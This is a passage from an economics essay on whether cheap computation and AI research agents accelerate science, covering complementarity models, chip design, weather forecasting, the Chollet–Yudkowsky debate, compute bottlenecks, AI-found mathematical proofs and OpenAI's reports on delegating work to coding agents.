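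New tasks can cancel part of the gain from automation. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5 and a third of spending on machines, infinitely good machines sped up research 2.25 times. If the machines also increased the human work needed for each result by a quarter, the speed-up would be only 1.8 times. Presumably physicists do the extra work because it makes the results better, and a simple count of results wouldn't measure that improvement.

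Jones gives no figures for the field's output or for the cost of its data analysis, so the case illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure it. Asking how much computers "sped up" a field can also be misleading, because a modern collider experiment would produce almost nothing without computers, but once physicists have enough computing to analyse their collisions, more of it can't replace a larger accelerator. Jones names particle physics and drug development as fields where even superintelligence might speed up progress only modestly, because experiments make up so much of the work.

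### Chips that help design chips

Chip design is the closest historical example of the feedback loop in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Engineers drew the first microprocessors largely by hand. Software later took over much of the placing of transistors, the routing of wires between them and the simulation of the circuit before manufacture. Nobody could place billions of transistors by hand, so each generation of chips depended on computers built from earlier chips.

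Yet the industry needed 18 times as much research effort just to keep chip density doubling at the same pace, and the feedback loop never led to runaway progress.

Figures from Bloom and colleagues show roughly how far the loop was from sustaining itself. They found that each 1 percent improvement in chips lowered research productivity by about 0.2 percent, so every doubling of density needed about 15 percent more research effort than the one before. Their measure of effort leaves out faster computers, so the 0.2 percent decline is what remained after researchers had benefited from better computers.

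Suppose that computers made up 10 percent of spending on chip research, an invented figure, and that they became more useful in proportion to chip density. By Jones's rule for small improvements, chips that were 1 percent denser then sped up research by 0.1 percent, while the problems must have become about 0.3 percent harder. If computers had made up 30 percent of spending, the two effects would have cancelled out, and a constant number of researchers could have kept Moore's Law going. With a larger share, progress would have accelerated. Whatever the true share was, it would have had to be about 20 percentage points higher for the two effects to cancel out.

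The gap isn't enormous, but faster computers alone would probably not have closed it. If σ is below 1, computers' share of spending shrinks as they get cheaper, so to close the gap they would have had to take over more of the tasks. Many of the remaining tasks were physical. Engineers had to find materials and manufacturing methods that worked at ever smaller sizes, and a faster computer doesn't get a trial batch through the factory much sooner. The loop also had no link from better chips to more chip engineers, and that kind of link matters a great deal in forecasts about AI.

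### Weather, oil and games

In some fields, computation is such a large part of the work that researchers can estimate how much results improve when they use more of it. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) did this for five fields in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measuring the computing power each field used rather than the money spent on it.

| Field | Yearly growth in computing used | Gain associated with ten times as much computing |
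|---|---|---|
| Weather (US forecasts three days ahead) | 51% | Temperature error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Oil exploration (BP's offshore wells) | 70% | Drilling success rate up 43 percentage points |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points more on a 100-point accuracy scale |
| Chess | 38% | 242 rating points |
| Go | 95% | 246 rating points |

Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each box affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. Forecasters also run each model many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the work by another 50 to 100. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees. The error fell by a third of a degree for every tenfold increase in computing, so the full improvement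 took several hundred million times as much computing.

The fields improved steadily, but only because computing grew exponentially. Thompson and colleagues find that differences in computing power account for 49 to 94 percent of the differences in performance.

Those percentages probably overstate the role of computing. Satellites and software improved along with computing power and forecasts, and a regression of one trend on another attributes to computing the effects of anything else that improved at the same time. In chess, computing appears to explain 88 percent of the variation. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a test which suggests that better software alone would have been enough, because a modern chess program could have played at the world champion's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

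The evidence of cause and effect is better for weather, because American forecasters test the value of a larger computer by letting a calculation run longer than usual. The oil estimate is the least believable. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At the estimated 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that should have raised its drilling success rate by more than 200 points. Thompson and colleagues offset this by estimating that drilling became 14 points harder every year, or nearly 300 points in total. Neither total makes sense for a success rate, which can only vary between 0 and 100 percent. Computing clearly did help, since about 70 percent of wells succeed with three-dimensional underground maps, compared with 30 to 35 percent without them.

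### Diminishing returns to computation

Diminishing returns to computation and complementarity both make extra computing less useful than expected, but they are different problems. A weather centre with a powerful computer but too few satellites has a bottleneck, and buying satellites will make the spare computing useful. A centre that has enough of everything else and still needs ten times the computing for each small improvement faces diminishing returns.

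Thompson and colleagues can't tell the two apart. Their equation multiplies computing by labour and other capital, which assumes that σ is 1, and their data cover only computing. They find that performance rises with computing power raised to an exponent between 0.02 and 0.11.

Exponents that small would greatly weaken the argument from cheap computation. In Jones's model, a computer that is 100 million times faster gets 100 million times as much done on its task. But an economist who can run 100 million regressions learns little from the last million. If a task's useful output rises with computing to the power of 0.1, 100 million times as much computing raises that output by a factor of only 6.3. With computing at a third of research spending and σ at 1, research would speed up by a factor of less than two over fifty years, instead of 464. The small exponent could explain why research didn't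 take off, even if σ isn't low.

The exponents depend heavily on the scale, however. Ten times the computing adds 242 points to a chess program's rating, which is a small gain relative to a rating of 3,500. With that gain, the program should score about 80 percent against the same program without the extra computing. Measured by the odds of winning, this is a fourfold gain, a much better return. Research has no agreed scale, so it's hard to say how quickly the returns to computing diminish there.

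### The argument from chemistry

The writer Ramez Naam used diminishing returns to argue that AI won't improve itself explosively. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes and answers this argument. Naam's main example is computational chemistry, which calculates how molecules behave from the laws of physics. Chemists can now buy trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s, but the calculations are still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule.

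How much a trillionfold increase in computing power helps depends on the method. If the work grows with the square of the molecule's size, as in the fastest and least accurate methods, chemists can handle molecules a million times larger. If it grows with the seventh power, they can handle molecules about 50 times larger. If it doubles with every added particle, they can add only about 40 particles.

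Naam applied the same reasoning to AI. If designing a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard, an AI with twice the ability of the team that built it could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as that team, or 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself. Each generation would be less intelligent than the last. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent mind.

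Gwern also gives more general replies. Many problems are hard only if you insist on a perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through many cities is famously difficult, but researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, as when a warehouse puts barcodes on the floor so that its robots don't need good vision. Naam held computing fixed, but an AI can acquire more computers. Small advantages can also have large consequences. In Gwern's example, a chess program that should score 94 percent against the best human player in a single game would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

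Protein folding supports the point about approximation. Naam mentioned it as a problem that can be exponentially hard, and a method that checked every possible shape would never finish. AlphaFold avoided that search by learning from known structures. Steeply diminishing returns to one method therefore don't rule out a much better one.

Gwern's replies refute the claim that complexity theory sets a low limit on AI, but they don't show that the returns to computation are high in practice. Chemists have used approximations for decades and gained trillions of times more computing, yet the cost of developing new drugs kept rising.

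### What limited each field, and which fields are missing

| Field | What computers took over | Main limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Much of the analysis of molecules, genes and protein structures | Experiments (unreliable disease models, costly trials), then regulation and competition from cheap older drugs |
| Particle physics | Sorting and analysing collisions | Experiments and human judgement |
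| Chip design | Layout, wiring and simulation | Problem difficulty and manufacturing experiments |
| Weather forecasting | Solving the equations of the atmosphere | Problem difficulty |
| Computational chemistry | Calculating how molecules behave | Problem difficulty |
| Oil exploration | Turning seismic echoes into underground maps | Problem difficulty, as the easy sites ran out |

In most of these fields, the visible limits were experiments or the problem itself. Human judgement is less prominent here than in the argument about inverting matrices, where people still had to choose the hypothesis. It may have mattered more than it appears to in the table, since people had to think of better disease models and manufacturing methods.

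These fields are not a random sample. Scannell and co-authors chose the name Eroom's Law to draw attention to the striking contrast between cheap tools and expensive drugs, and economists discuss drug discovery because of it. Thompson and colleagues chose fields where computing obviously mattered and performance was easy to measure. They also cite 690 examples of high-performance computing helping businesses and scientists, collected by Hyperion, a firm that studies the computing industry, but such a collection could easily leave out failures.

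Computing did greatly speed up some activities. Chess programs improved from novice level to far above the best humans in about sixty years. Genome sequencing became millions of times cheaper, though advances in chemistry also contributed a lot. Calculating mathematical tables once employed many people, and computers now do it almost for free.

When a task is fully automated, it tends to stop being a field and become a tool for other fields, so we rarely think of it as a field that computers transformed. Sequencing a genome was once a major scientific project and is now a routine step in medical research. Genome sequencing would be one of the greatest accelerations in the history of science if we counted it as a field, but we miss that acceleration when we count it as part of curing disease, a process that became less productive.

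Adding the successes would therefore change the picture, but it wouldn't refute complementarity. If research has bottlenecks, progress should be very fast on narrow tasks that computers do almost entirely, and much slower on broad goals that also need other work. Much stronger evidence against bottlenecks would be a broad goal that advanced thousands of times faster after computers took over one of its tasks, and none of these cases shows anything close to that. But six fields are a small sample, and people picked them knowing how they turned out. A fairer test would list the fields that spent heavily on calculation in 1960 and follow all of them, including those that have since turned into software.

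## Whether the record of computation applies to thinking

In most of those fields, researchers with plenty of computing still had to wait for experiments, or found that their problems were getting harder. Machines that can think might run into the same limits, but they might also help with both, so they could do much more for research than cheap computation did.

### Why thinking might be different

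Computers did only the tasks that somebody had programmed them to do. When they became a million times faster at fitting equations to data, people still had to choose which data to collect. An AI system with the abilities of a good researcher could make that choice. It could also take over tasks without waiting for somebody to write a program for each one, switch from analysis to experimental design when design was holding a project back, and reorganise the project so that it needed fewer experiments. Until recently only people could do these things. If a shortage of such work kept research slow, cheap computation never relieved it, and the history of cheap computation is evidence about better tools rather than about more or better researchers.

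The list of tasks that computers did kept growing, but people had to invent the machines and write the programs, so even automation used up scarce human thinking.

Those people also never thought any faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that essentially unchanged human brains produced all the technology in history. Under Moore's Law, engineers who thought at a constant speed doubled the speed of computers about every 18 months. If the engineers had been running on those computers, the first doubling would have taken 18 months, the next 9, the one after that 4.5, and so on, and computers would have become infinitely fast after 36 months.

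Yudkowsky claims only that research should go substantially faster if researchers can speed up their own thinking. He doesn't offer the scenario as a forecast, and accepts that fast thinkers would have to wait for experiments and new factories. It would be a strange coincidence if chips became harder to improve at exactly the rate that the engineers sped up. The argument assumes that thinking was a large part of what limited chip design, and an engineer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the factory to finish a trial batch.

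### What happened when the number of researchers grew

A good reply is that history does contain a test of adding more thought. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell slightly. The people behind that increase could form hypotheses, switch between tasks and redesign experiments, all of which computers supposedly could not do. Research also still requires experiments, materials and waiting, whoever does the thinking, as when a trial has to follow patients for five years.

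But this is poor evidence of complementarity. Research effort includes people, equipment and experiments, and laboratories bought more of all three. A shortage of any one thing that money can buy is therefore unlikely to explain why growth didn't rise. More likely, ideas got harder to find, additional researchers contributed less than earlier ones, or progress depended on something money can't buy, such as time.

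If ideas got harder to find, they got harder to find for any thinker, including AI. The other two possibilities may not apply to AI, because having more people is different from having faster or more capable minds.

Additional researchers may contribute less because they duplicate each other's work. If two teams race to the same discovery, both teams' work counts as research effort, but it yields only one discovery. This could be a bigger problem for AI, since copies of one model will tend to have the same ideas, although copies could also divide up the work more strictly than rival professors do. AI has a clearer advantage in talent, because a field that grows 20-fold probably has to hire people who are less able or less keen than its first members, whereas an AI company can run as many copies of its best system as its chips allow. AI probably also has an advantage in coordination, since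 human researchers spend years in school learning what others already know, and then communicate through speech and papers.

Yudkowsky illustrates the coordination problem with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, faced more than 50,000 people on the internet. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the team. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of how badly human minds combine. He adds in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the example a lot.

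The total effect of these losses is a guess. Tom Davidson guessed that a thousandfold increase in AI researchers had raised the effective supply only about tenfold, which is the cube root. The same discount would reduce the 23-fold rise in American research effort to less than threefold, and the 41-fold fall in research productivity to about fivefold. This discount is probably too large, because AI grew much faster than research as a whole and fast growth makes recruiting harder. Even so, a good part of the measured decline could come from these losses rather than from ideas being harder to find.

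The record doesn't show what faster thinking would do, because nobody has ever observed researchers who think ten times faster. Yudkowsky argues that science benefits much more from extra time than from extra people, since many discoveries have to build on earlier ones. Intel, for example, has not produced new chips twice as quickly by doubling its research staff. If discoveries mostly have to come in sequence, a million slow AI researchers might add little, but fast ones could go through the sequence sooner. Their speed would give them extra time to think, which laboratories couldn't buy. The growth in researcher numbers would then be weak evidence about fast AI researchers, whose effect would depend on how much of each step is thinking and how much is waiting.

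Yudkowsky also suspects that human institutions waste much scientific effort. Old scientists may resist new ideas until they retire, researchers may pay attention to only a few leaders, and a large organisation may have room for only a handful of people who feel their work matters. Yudkowsky admits he is no expert on the sociology of science. Bad institutions can't be the main explanation in every field, because research productivity fell steeply in chips and seeds, where private firms had strong reasons not to waste money.

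Ideas may seem harder to find partly because of another human limit. As knowledge accumulates, each person can master a smaller share of it, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Jones suggests that AI could overcome this because one system can draw on many fields at once, and mentions GNoME, an AI tool that has found candidate materials by combining elements in ways that people had missed. If specialists have missed good ideas that lie between their fields, AI might find some of them fairly easily. No one has measured how much of the decline in research productivity comes from the burden of knowledge.

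### Chollet's prediction of a stall

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet made an early version of the argument from cheap computation. He wrote that computers were a million times faster than in 1960 but that knowledge of computer science was only a few times broader. He added that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. Because resources grew exponentially while progress was roughly linear, Chollet expected a self-improving AI to stall.

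The claims about progress are impressions, and the one about algorithms looks too pessimistic. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a study of many classes of algorithm over several decades. On very large problems, close to half of the classes had hardly improved, about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had improved faster. An algorithm that doubles in efficiency every three years becomes about 100,000 times more efficient in fifty years. Efficiency isn't the same as knowledge, but many algorithms got much more than a few times better.

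Chollet attributes stagnant research productivity to ideas getting harder, not to complementarity, in which a scarce input holds back an abundant one. The essay relies on a toy model in which a new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each has 100 units of effort to use on the remaining discoveries that add up to the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries have an impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concludes that progress gets exponentially harder.

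Chollet's numbers don't support that conclusion. If impact declined exponentially, it would fall by the same percentage with each additional researcher, but it falls by 61 percent from the first researcher to the second and by only 21 percent from the second to the third. Total impact grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, which predicts an impact of about 330 for the second researcher and 255 for the third. This pattern holds until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the available impact. Until then, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles their total impact, so an exponentially growing workforce produces exponential rather than linear progress.

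This also changes the forecast for AI. Chollet models an AI that gets faster with each discovery, while each discovery has a fixed fraction of the impact of the one before. The total it can learn is then finite, so its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress slows toward zero. With the square-root rule, an AI whose research speed rises in proportion to what it has learned would progress at a steady rate until it began to run out of discoveries. If its speed rose with the square of what it had learned, progress would be exponential. So the toy model can't rule out an intelligence explosion. Chollet also concedes that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make.

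Chollet returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, this time arguing from bottlenecks. He wrote that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts start to hold it back, and that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Yudkowsky guesses that giving AI researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold, while making their brains a thousand times faster and leaving their computers the same might speed it up 50-fold. If those guesses are right, brains limited progress much more than computers did, and the small benefit from faster computers would be a bad guide to the benefit from faster thinking.

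Both guesses still allow for large losses. Assuming that doubling both inputs doubles progress, they fit a σ of about 0.88, which is within the range of 0.83 to 1 that Davidson settled on. At that value, thinking and computing are complements, but only barely, and unlimited thinking speed would accelerate AI research by a factor in the thousands at most. Yudkowsky and the economists therefore agree that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how soon they would matter.

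In its reply, MIRI also grants that science has recently advanced at a roughly linear pace, and again blames human bureaucracy. It argues that intelligent agents get round bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. This is a good answer to the claim that growth can't be exponential, but a weak one to economists like Charles Jones, who expect people to keep getting round bottlenecks and so produce steady growth, as in the past.

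Another of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This shows that a machine can overtake accumulated human thinking. But AlphaGo Zero never had to wait for an experiment, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly without interacting with the real world.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

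Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss that limit in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but no car can cut it below the hour spent in the shop. They accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster.

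They think the comparison exaggerates the problem, because a researcher can often find a way to need fewer experiments, which a shopper can't do with groceries. Sometimes existing data already contain the answer. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, before astronomers tested it by photographing stars during the 1919 eclipse. A researcher can also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards. People already try to get by with fewer experiments when each one is expensive. Engineers fix software by trial and error, but they plan a space probe carefully and pack it with instruments.

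In drug discovery, a slightly more predictive laboratory test can be worth more than a great deal of extra screening. Better thinking might produce such a test, but researchers would still need results from patients to find out whether it predicts anything.

Yudkowsky also argues that experiments aren't the main limit in most fields today. Many laboratories shut down at night so that the researchers can sleep. If instruments were the bottleneck, somebody would keep them running, as astronomers do with large telescopes and physicists with accelerators. This is decent evidence that people are scarcer than machines in many laboratories, but it supports only a modest acceleration. If a laboratory uses its instruments for eight hours a day, researchers who never slept could use them three times as much, and would then need more instruments to go any faster. Some of the daytime work is also manual,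 and an AI can't take that over without a good robot.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is the Human Genome Project. By their account, planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept noticing bottlenecks and working on them. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment.

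Compared with the plan, the project saved 13 percent of the time and 10 percent of the money, so it hardly escaped its bottlenecks, although planners may have expected better methods when they set the schedule. But if it sequenced more than half of the genome in its last two years, the pace in those years was at least 5.5 times the average of the previous eleven. That improvement was large, but it took a long time to arrive and depended partly on building physical equipment.

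Jones's threshold for a tenfold acceleration, roughly half of human research tasks at σ = 0.5, helps show how much this kind of improvement could do. Jones applies it to a scenario from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which a data centre holds millions of AI geniuses that run at 10 to 100 times human speed. A tenfold acceleration won't happen if most research tasks have to take place outside the computer, however clever and numerous the geniuses are.

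The threshold is based on the assumption that each result needs as much work of every kind as before. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect dispute this. If 60 percent of human tasks stay out of reach, then by Jones's formula infinitely good machines could speed up research at most 6.25 times. If better-designed experiments halved the remaining human work behind each result, that ceiling would double to 12.5 times, which is past the threshold without any further automation.

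The ceiling depends heavily on which figures from the Human Genome Project one uses. A 10 percent saving, like the one in its budget, would raise the ceiling only from 6.25 to about 7, while an improvement as large as the one in its final two years would raise it above 30. Either way, sequencing is unusually easy to improve because it is one repetitive task with a clear result. The project is good evidence that researchers can speed up such a task, but much weaker evidence that they can speed up a whole field, since new drugs kept getting more expensive even as sequencing became cheap.

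It is also an example of human researchers getting around a bottleneck. They have done this throughout the history of computing, so the flat growth since the 1970s already includes their successes. To do better, AI has to redesign research faster than people did, or in ways they couldn't.

The room for that depends on the field. Pure mathematics, where AI has recently proved major results, needs almost no experiments. Jones expects that superintelligence could speed up mathematics and software design enormously, unlike fields that depend on experiments. AI research is in between. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they need a lot of chips.

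### Computation that does the thinking

For most of the period since the 1970s, a laboratory that bought more computation got more calculation, but now it can also get more thinking. Running a trained AI model takes a certain number of operations for each step of its work, so a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, or let the same copies think for longer. This removes some of the difference between computation and cognitive input that critics of the historical argument rely on.

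*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates three uses of compute in AI research. Inference compute runs existing models to do research, experimental compute tests new ideas, and training compute produces the next model. The same chips can often do any of the three, but one use can't fully substitute for another. A company running many models as researchers may lack the compute to test their ideas. If it has good ideas but too little training compute, it can't turn them into a better model.

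A shortage of training compute could be serious because many improvements in AI software work best in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software for training language models has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once training runs stopped growing. But this pattern may have arisen because researchers had the chips for large runs and looked for algorithms that suited them. Training also takes time. Forethought notes that a new model can take months to train, however fast its designers think, although more efficient software could shorten the runs.

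Companies publish very little about how they divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu used a report in which training got three times as much compute as research, but that report probably counted many experimental runs as training. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any company's research spending goes to inference.

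They calculate how much improvements in AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale of AI ability they use, would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9 percent, which they think is probably too high but rising.

Their figures can also show which bottleneck matters most once AI does all the thinking. The estimates they cite imply that when software becomes 1 percent more efficient, AI researchers become more capable, and that this is worth as much as having 1 to 2 percent more AI researchers. Another estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. Suppose AI researchers take over that third of spending and experiments take the rest. Suppose also that 1 percent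 more research effort eventually makes software 1 percent more efficient, which is roughly the return that Cunningham and colleagues assume. Then progress accelerates only if each 1 percent improvement in software efficiency adds more than 1 percent to research effort.

| What more efficient software improves | Research effort gained per 1 percent improvement |
|---|---|
| Only the ability of AI researchers | 0.3 to 0.65 percent |
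| Their ability and how many copies the chips can run | 0.7 to 0.98 percent |
| Ability, copies and the number of useful experiments | 1.3 to 1.65 percent |

Better software probably lets the same chips run more copies of an AI. It may also let them run more useful experiments, but that depends on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments. By these rough figures, the answer to that one question determines whether the result is acceleration or slowdown. The inputs are uncertain, especially the value of more capable AI, which is estimated from old studies of other models.

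The table also assumes that thinking and experiments keep the same shares of spending, as they would if σ were 1. If they are complements, thinking's share will shrink as thinking gets cheaper, just as computers' share of American income shrank after 2000. Each further improvement in AI would then add less to research effort.

How soon this would happen depends a lot on σ. With equal weights on thinking and experimental compute, a hundredfold increase in thinking speeds up progress tenfold if σ is 1 and about sixfold if σ is 0.83. For a thousandfold increase, the speedups are about 32-fold and tenfold. Forethought therefore thinks compute bottlenecks probably wouldn't block the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but could well stop the later ones.

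Forethought also questions whether the weak-link model fits AI research. There may be several routes to better AI, such as improving the software around a model, generating better training data or learning more from small experiments. If any of these needs little compute, researchers can take it, and progress then depends on the best available route instead of the scarcest input. Other sciences could also have several routes, but a drug company can't choose one that avoids testing drugs in people.

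### The premise behind the analogy

The history of computation carries over to thinking only if a large part of research will remain essential even though machines can neither do it nor greatly reduce the need for it. That is plausible for drug development and doubtful for mathematics, and in AI research it depends mostly on how large experiments have to be. Someone who rejects this premise can accept everything economists say about cheap computers and still expect cheap thinking to speed up research enormously. On that view, computers made little difference because researchers were short of thought, which AI would supply.

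## Evidence from AI systems that do research work

If a shortage of thinking has held research back, machines that supply more of it should help pure mathematics far more than drug development, as Benjamin Jones predicted in 2025. AI systems now do enough research to compare the two fields, with AI research as an intermediate case.

Mathematics has sped up, which suggests that AI is more than a better calculator. But new drugs are not arriving much faster, as they should be if clever planning could replace most experiments.

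### Mathematics

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of the difference between calculating and thinking. If it is true, infinitely many numbers, called the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all lie on one line. By 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had used computers to confirm this for trillions of them. A computer a million times faster would still have left infinitely many unchecked. A proof needed an argument that covered all of them, which no amount of arithmetic would have produced.

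The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program checks mechanically that every step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to read the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A version with only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one by computer as well (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). People still have to check that the final theorem really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra axioms, but that takes much less time.

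Checking proofs used to be a serious bottleneck in mathematics. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, in 1998. After several years, the referees were only 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, and Hales and a large team didn't finish a full computer check until 2014. Jones notes that when σ is low, one mistake can ruin a result, so researchers add checking tasks. Jones also notes that AI could then take on many more tasks if it could verify its own work. Lean comes close to giving AI this ability in mathematics.

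One famous proof is a poor sample, since nobody outside the companies knows how many other famous problems the same systems failed to solve. OpenAI's results are more useful because we know roughly how many problems its model was given. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

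About 45 percent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The remaining 400 or so need human readers. At a week per paper, one specialist would need about eight years to read them. OpenAI withdrew three after a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

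People also posed the problems and picked which ones to try. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). OpenAI also proved in October that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Outside experts accepted that proof in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on.

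Mathematicians built up the list of open problems over decades, and a new method solves the ones it can almost at once, so the count of 372 solved problems does not show how much faster mathematics now moves. Suppose mathematicians used to solve 2 percent of such a list each year, or 80 problems. The 372 would then equal nearly five years' work, but if the same model solved only 40 more the next year, the acceleration would already be over. The count also treats all problems as equally important, includes partial progress, and leaves out the cost of the computing.

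Besides solving stated problems, mathematicians invent concepts, decide what is worth proving and learn from each other's proofs. Since mathematics spends very little on machines, Jones's ceiling on the speedup at σ = 0.5 is roughly 1/q², where q is the fraction of their present work that mathematicians keep. Infinitely good AI would speed mathematics up about fourfold if it took over half of the work, and about a hundredfold if it took over 90 percent. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth.

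### What OpenAI's researchers hand to machines

OpenAI has published more detail than any other AI company on how much AI speeds up its own research. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, the company's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one that a researcher worked. Researchers wrote more code and ran more experiments per person, but they also had more computing power.

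OpenAI warns that progress probably won't keep pace with these inputs. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, with compute as another limit. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. In more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

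One bottleneck, technical support, did shrink. Researchers used to post many questions in an internal help channel, but they posted fewer as agents got better at fixing broken infrastructure. One support team stopped holding office hours and went back to improving the systems.

OpenAI published a second report in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks in writing the code that runs models for users.

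Suppose each success saves all of the human time and each failure saves none. A success rate of 46 percent lets researchers get through such tasks 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. In a project split equally between monitoring and model-serving code, people would still have to do 48 percent of the work, so it would go about 2.1 times as fast. Even if AI systems succeeded at every monitoring task, the project would go only 2.7 times as fast. Both calculations overstate the speedup, because failures take time to notice and clean up.

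They also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better AI may not explain the whole rise. The rise also can't be used to calculate the automation share, which requires a list of all the tasks. Jones suggests building such lists from benchmarks like PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI at the time could do 21 percent of them. But replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents still do open-ended work badly. The paper leaves open whether AI needs that skill to improve itself.

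OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. If σ between people and compute is 1, the two losses would slow the team equally when people have a weight of about 41 percent and compute 59 percent. Either loss would then slow the team by about a fifth, which implies that the agents make it roughly 1.23 times as fast. With σ at 0.5 the speed-up is 1.26 times, so the estimate hardly depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. It relies on researchers judging their own productivity correctly, which they may not.

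The September report contains some evidence that chips are scarce at OpenAI. In August, a new security rule restricted where researchers could run one family of models. That family's allocation of chips fell by 59 percent in a week, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the lost allocation. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, since a company short of ideas to test would have left more of the chips idle. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, however.

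### Whether AI companies are progressing faster

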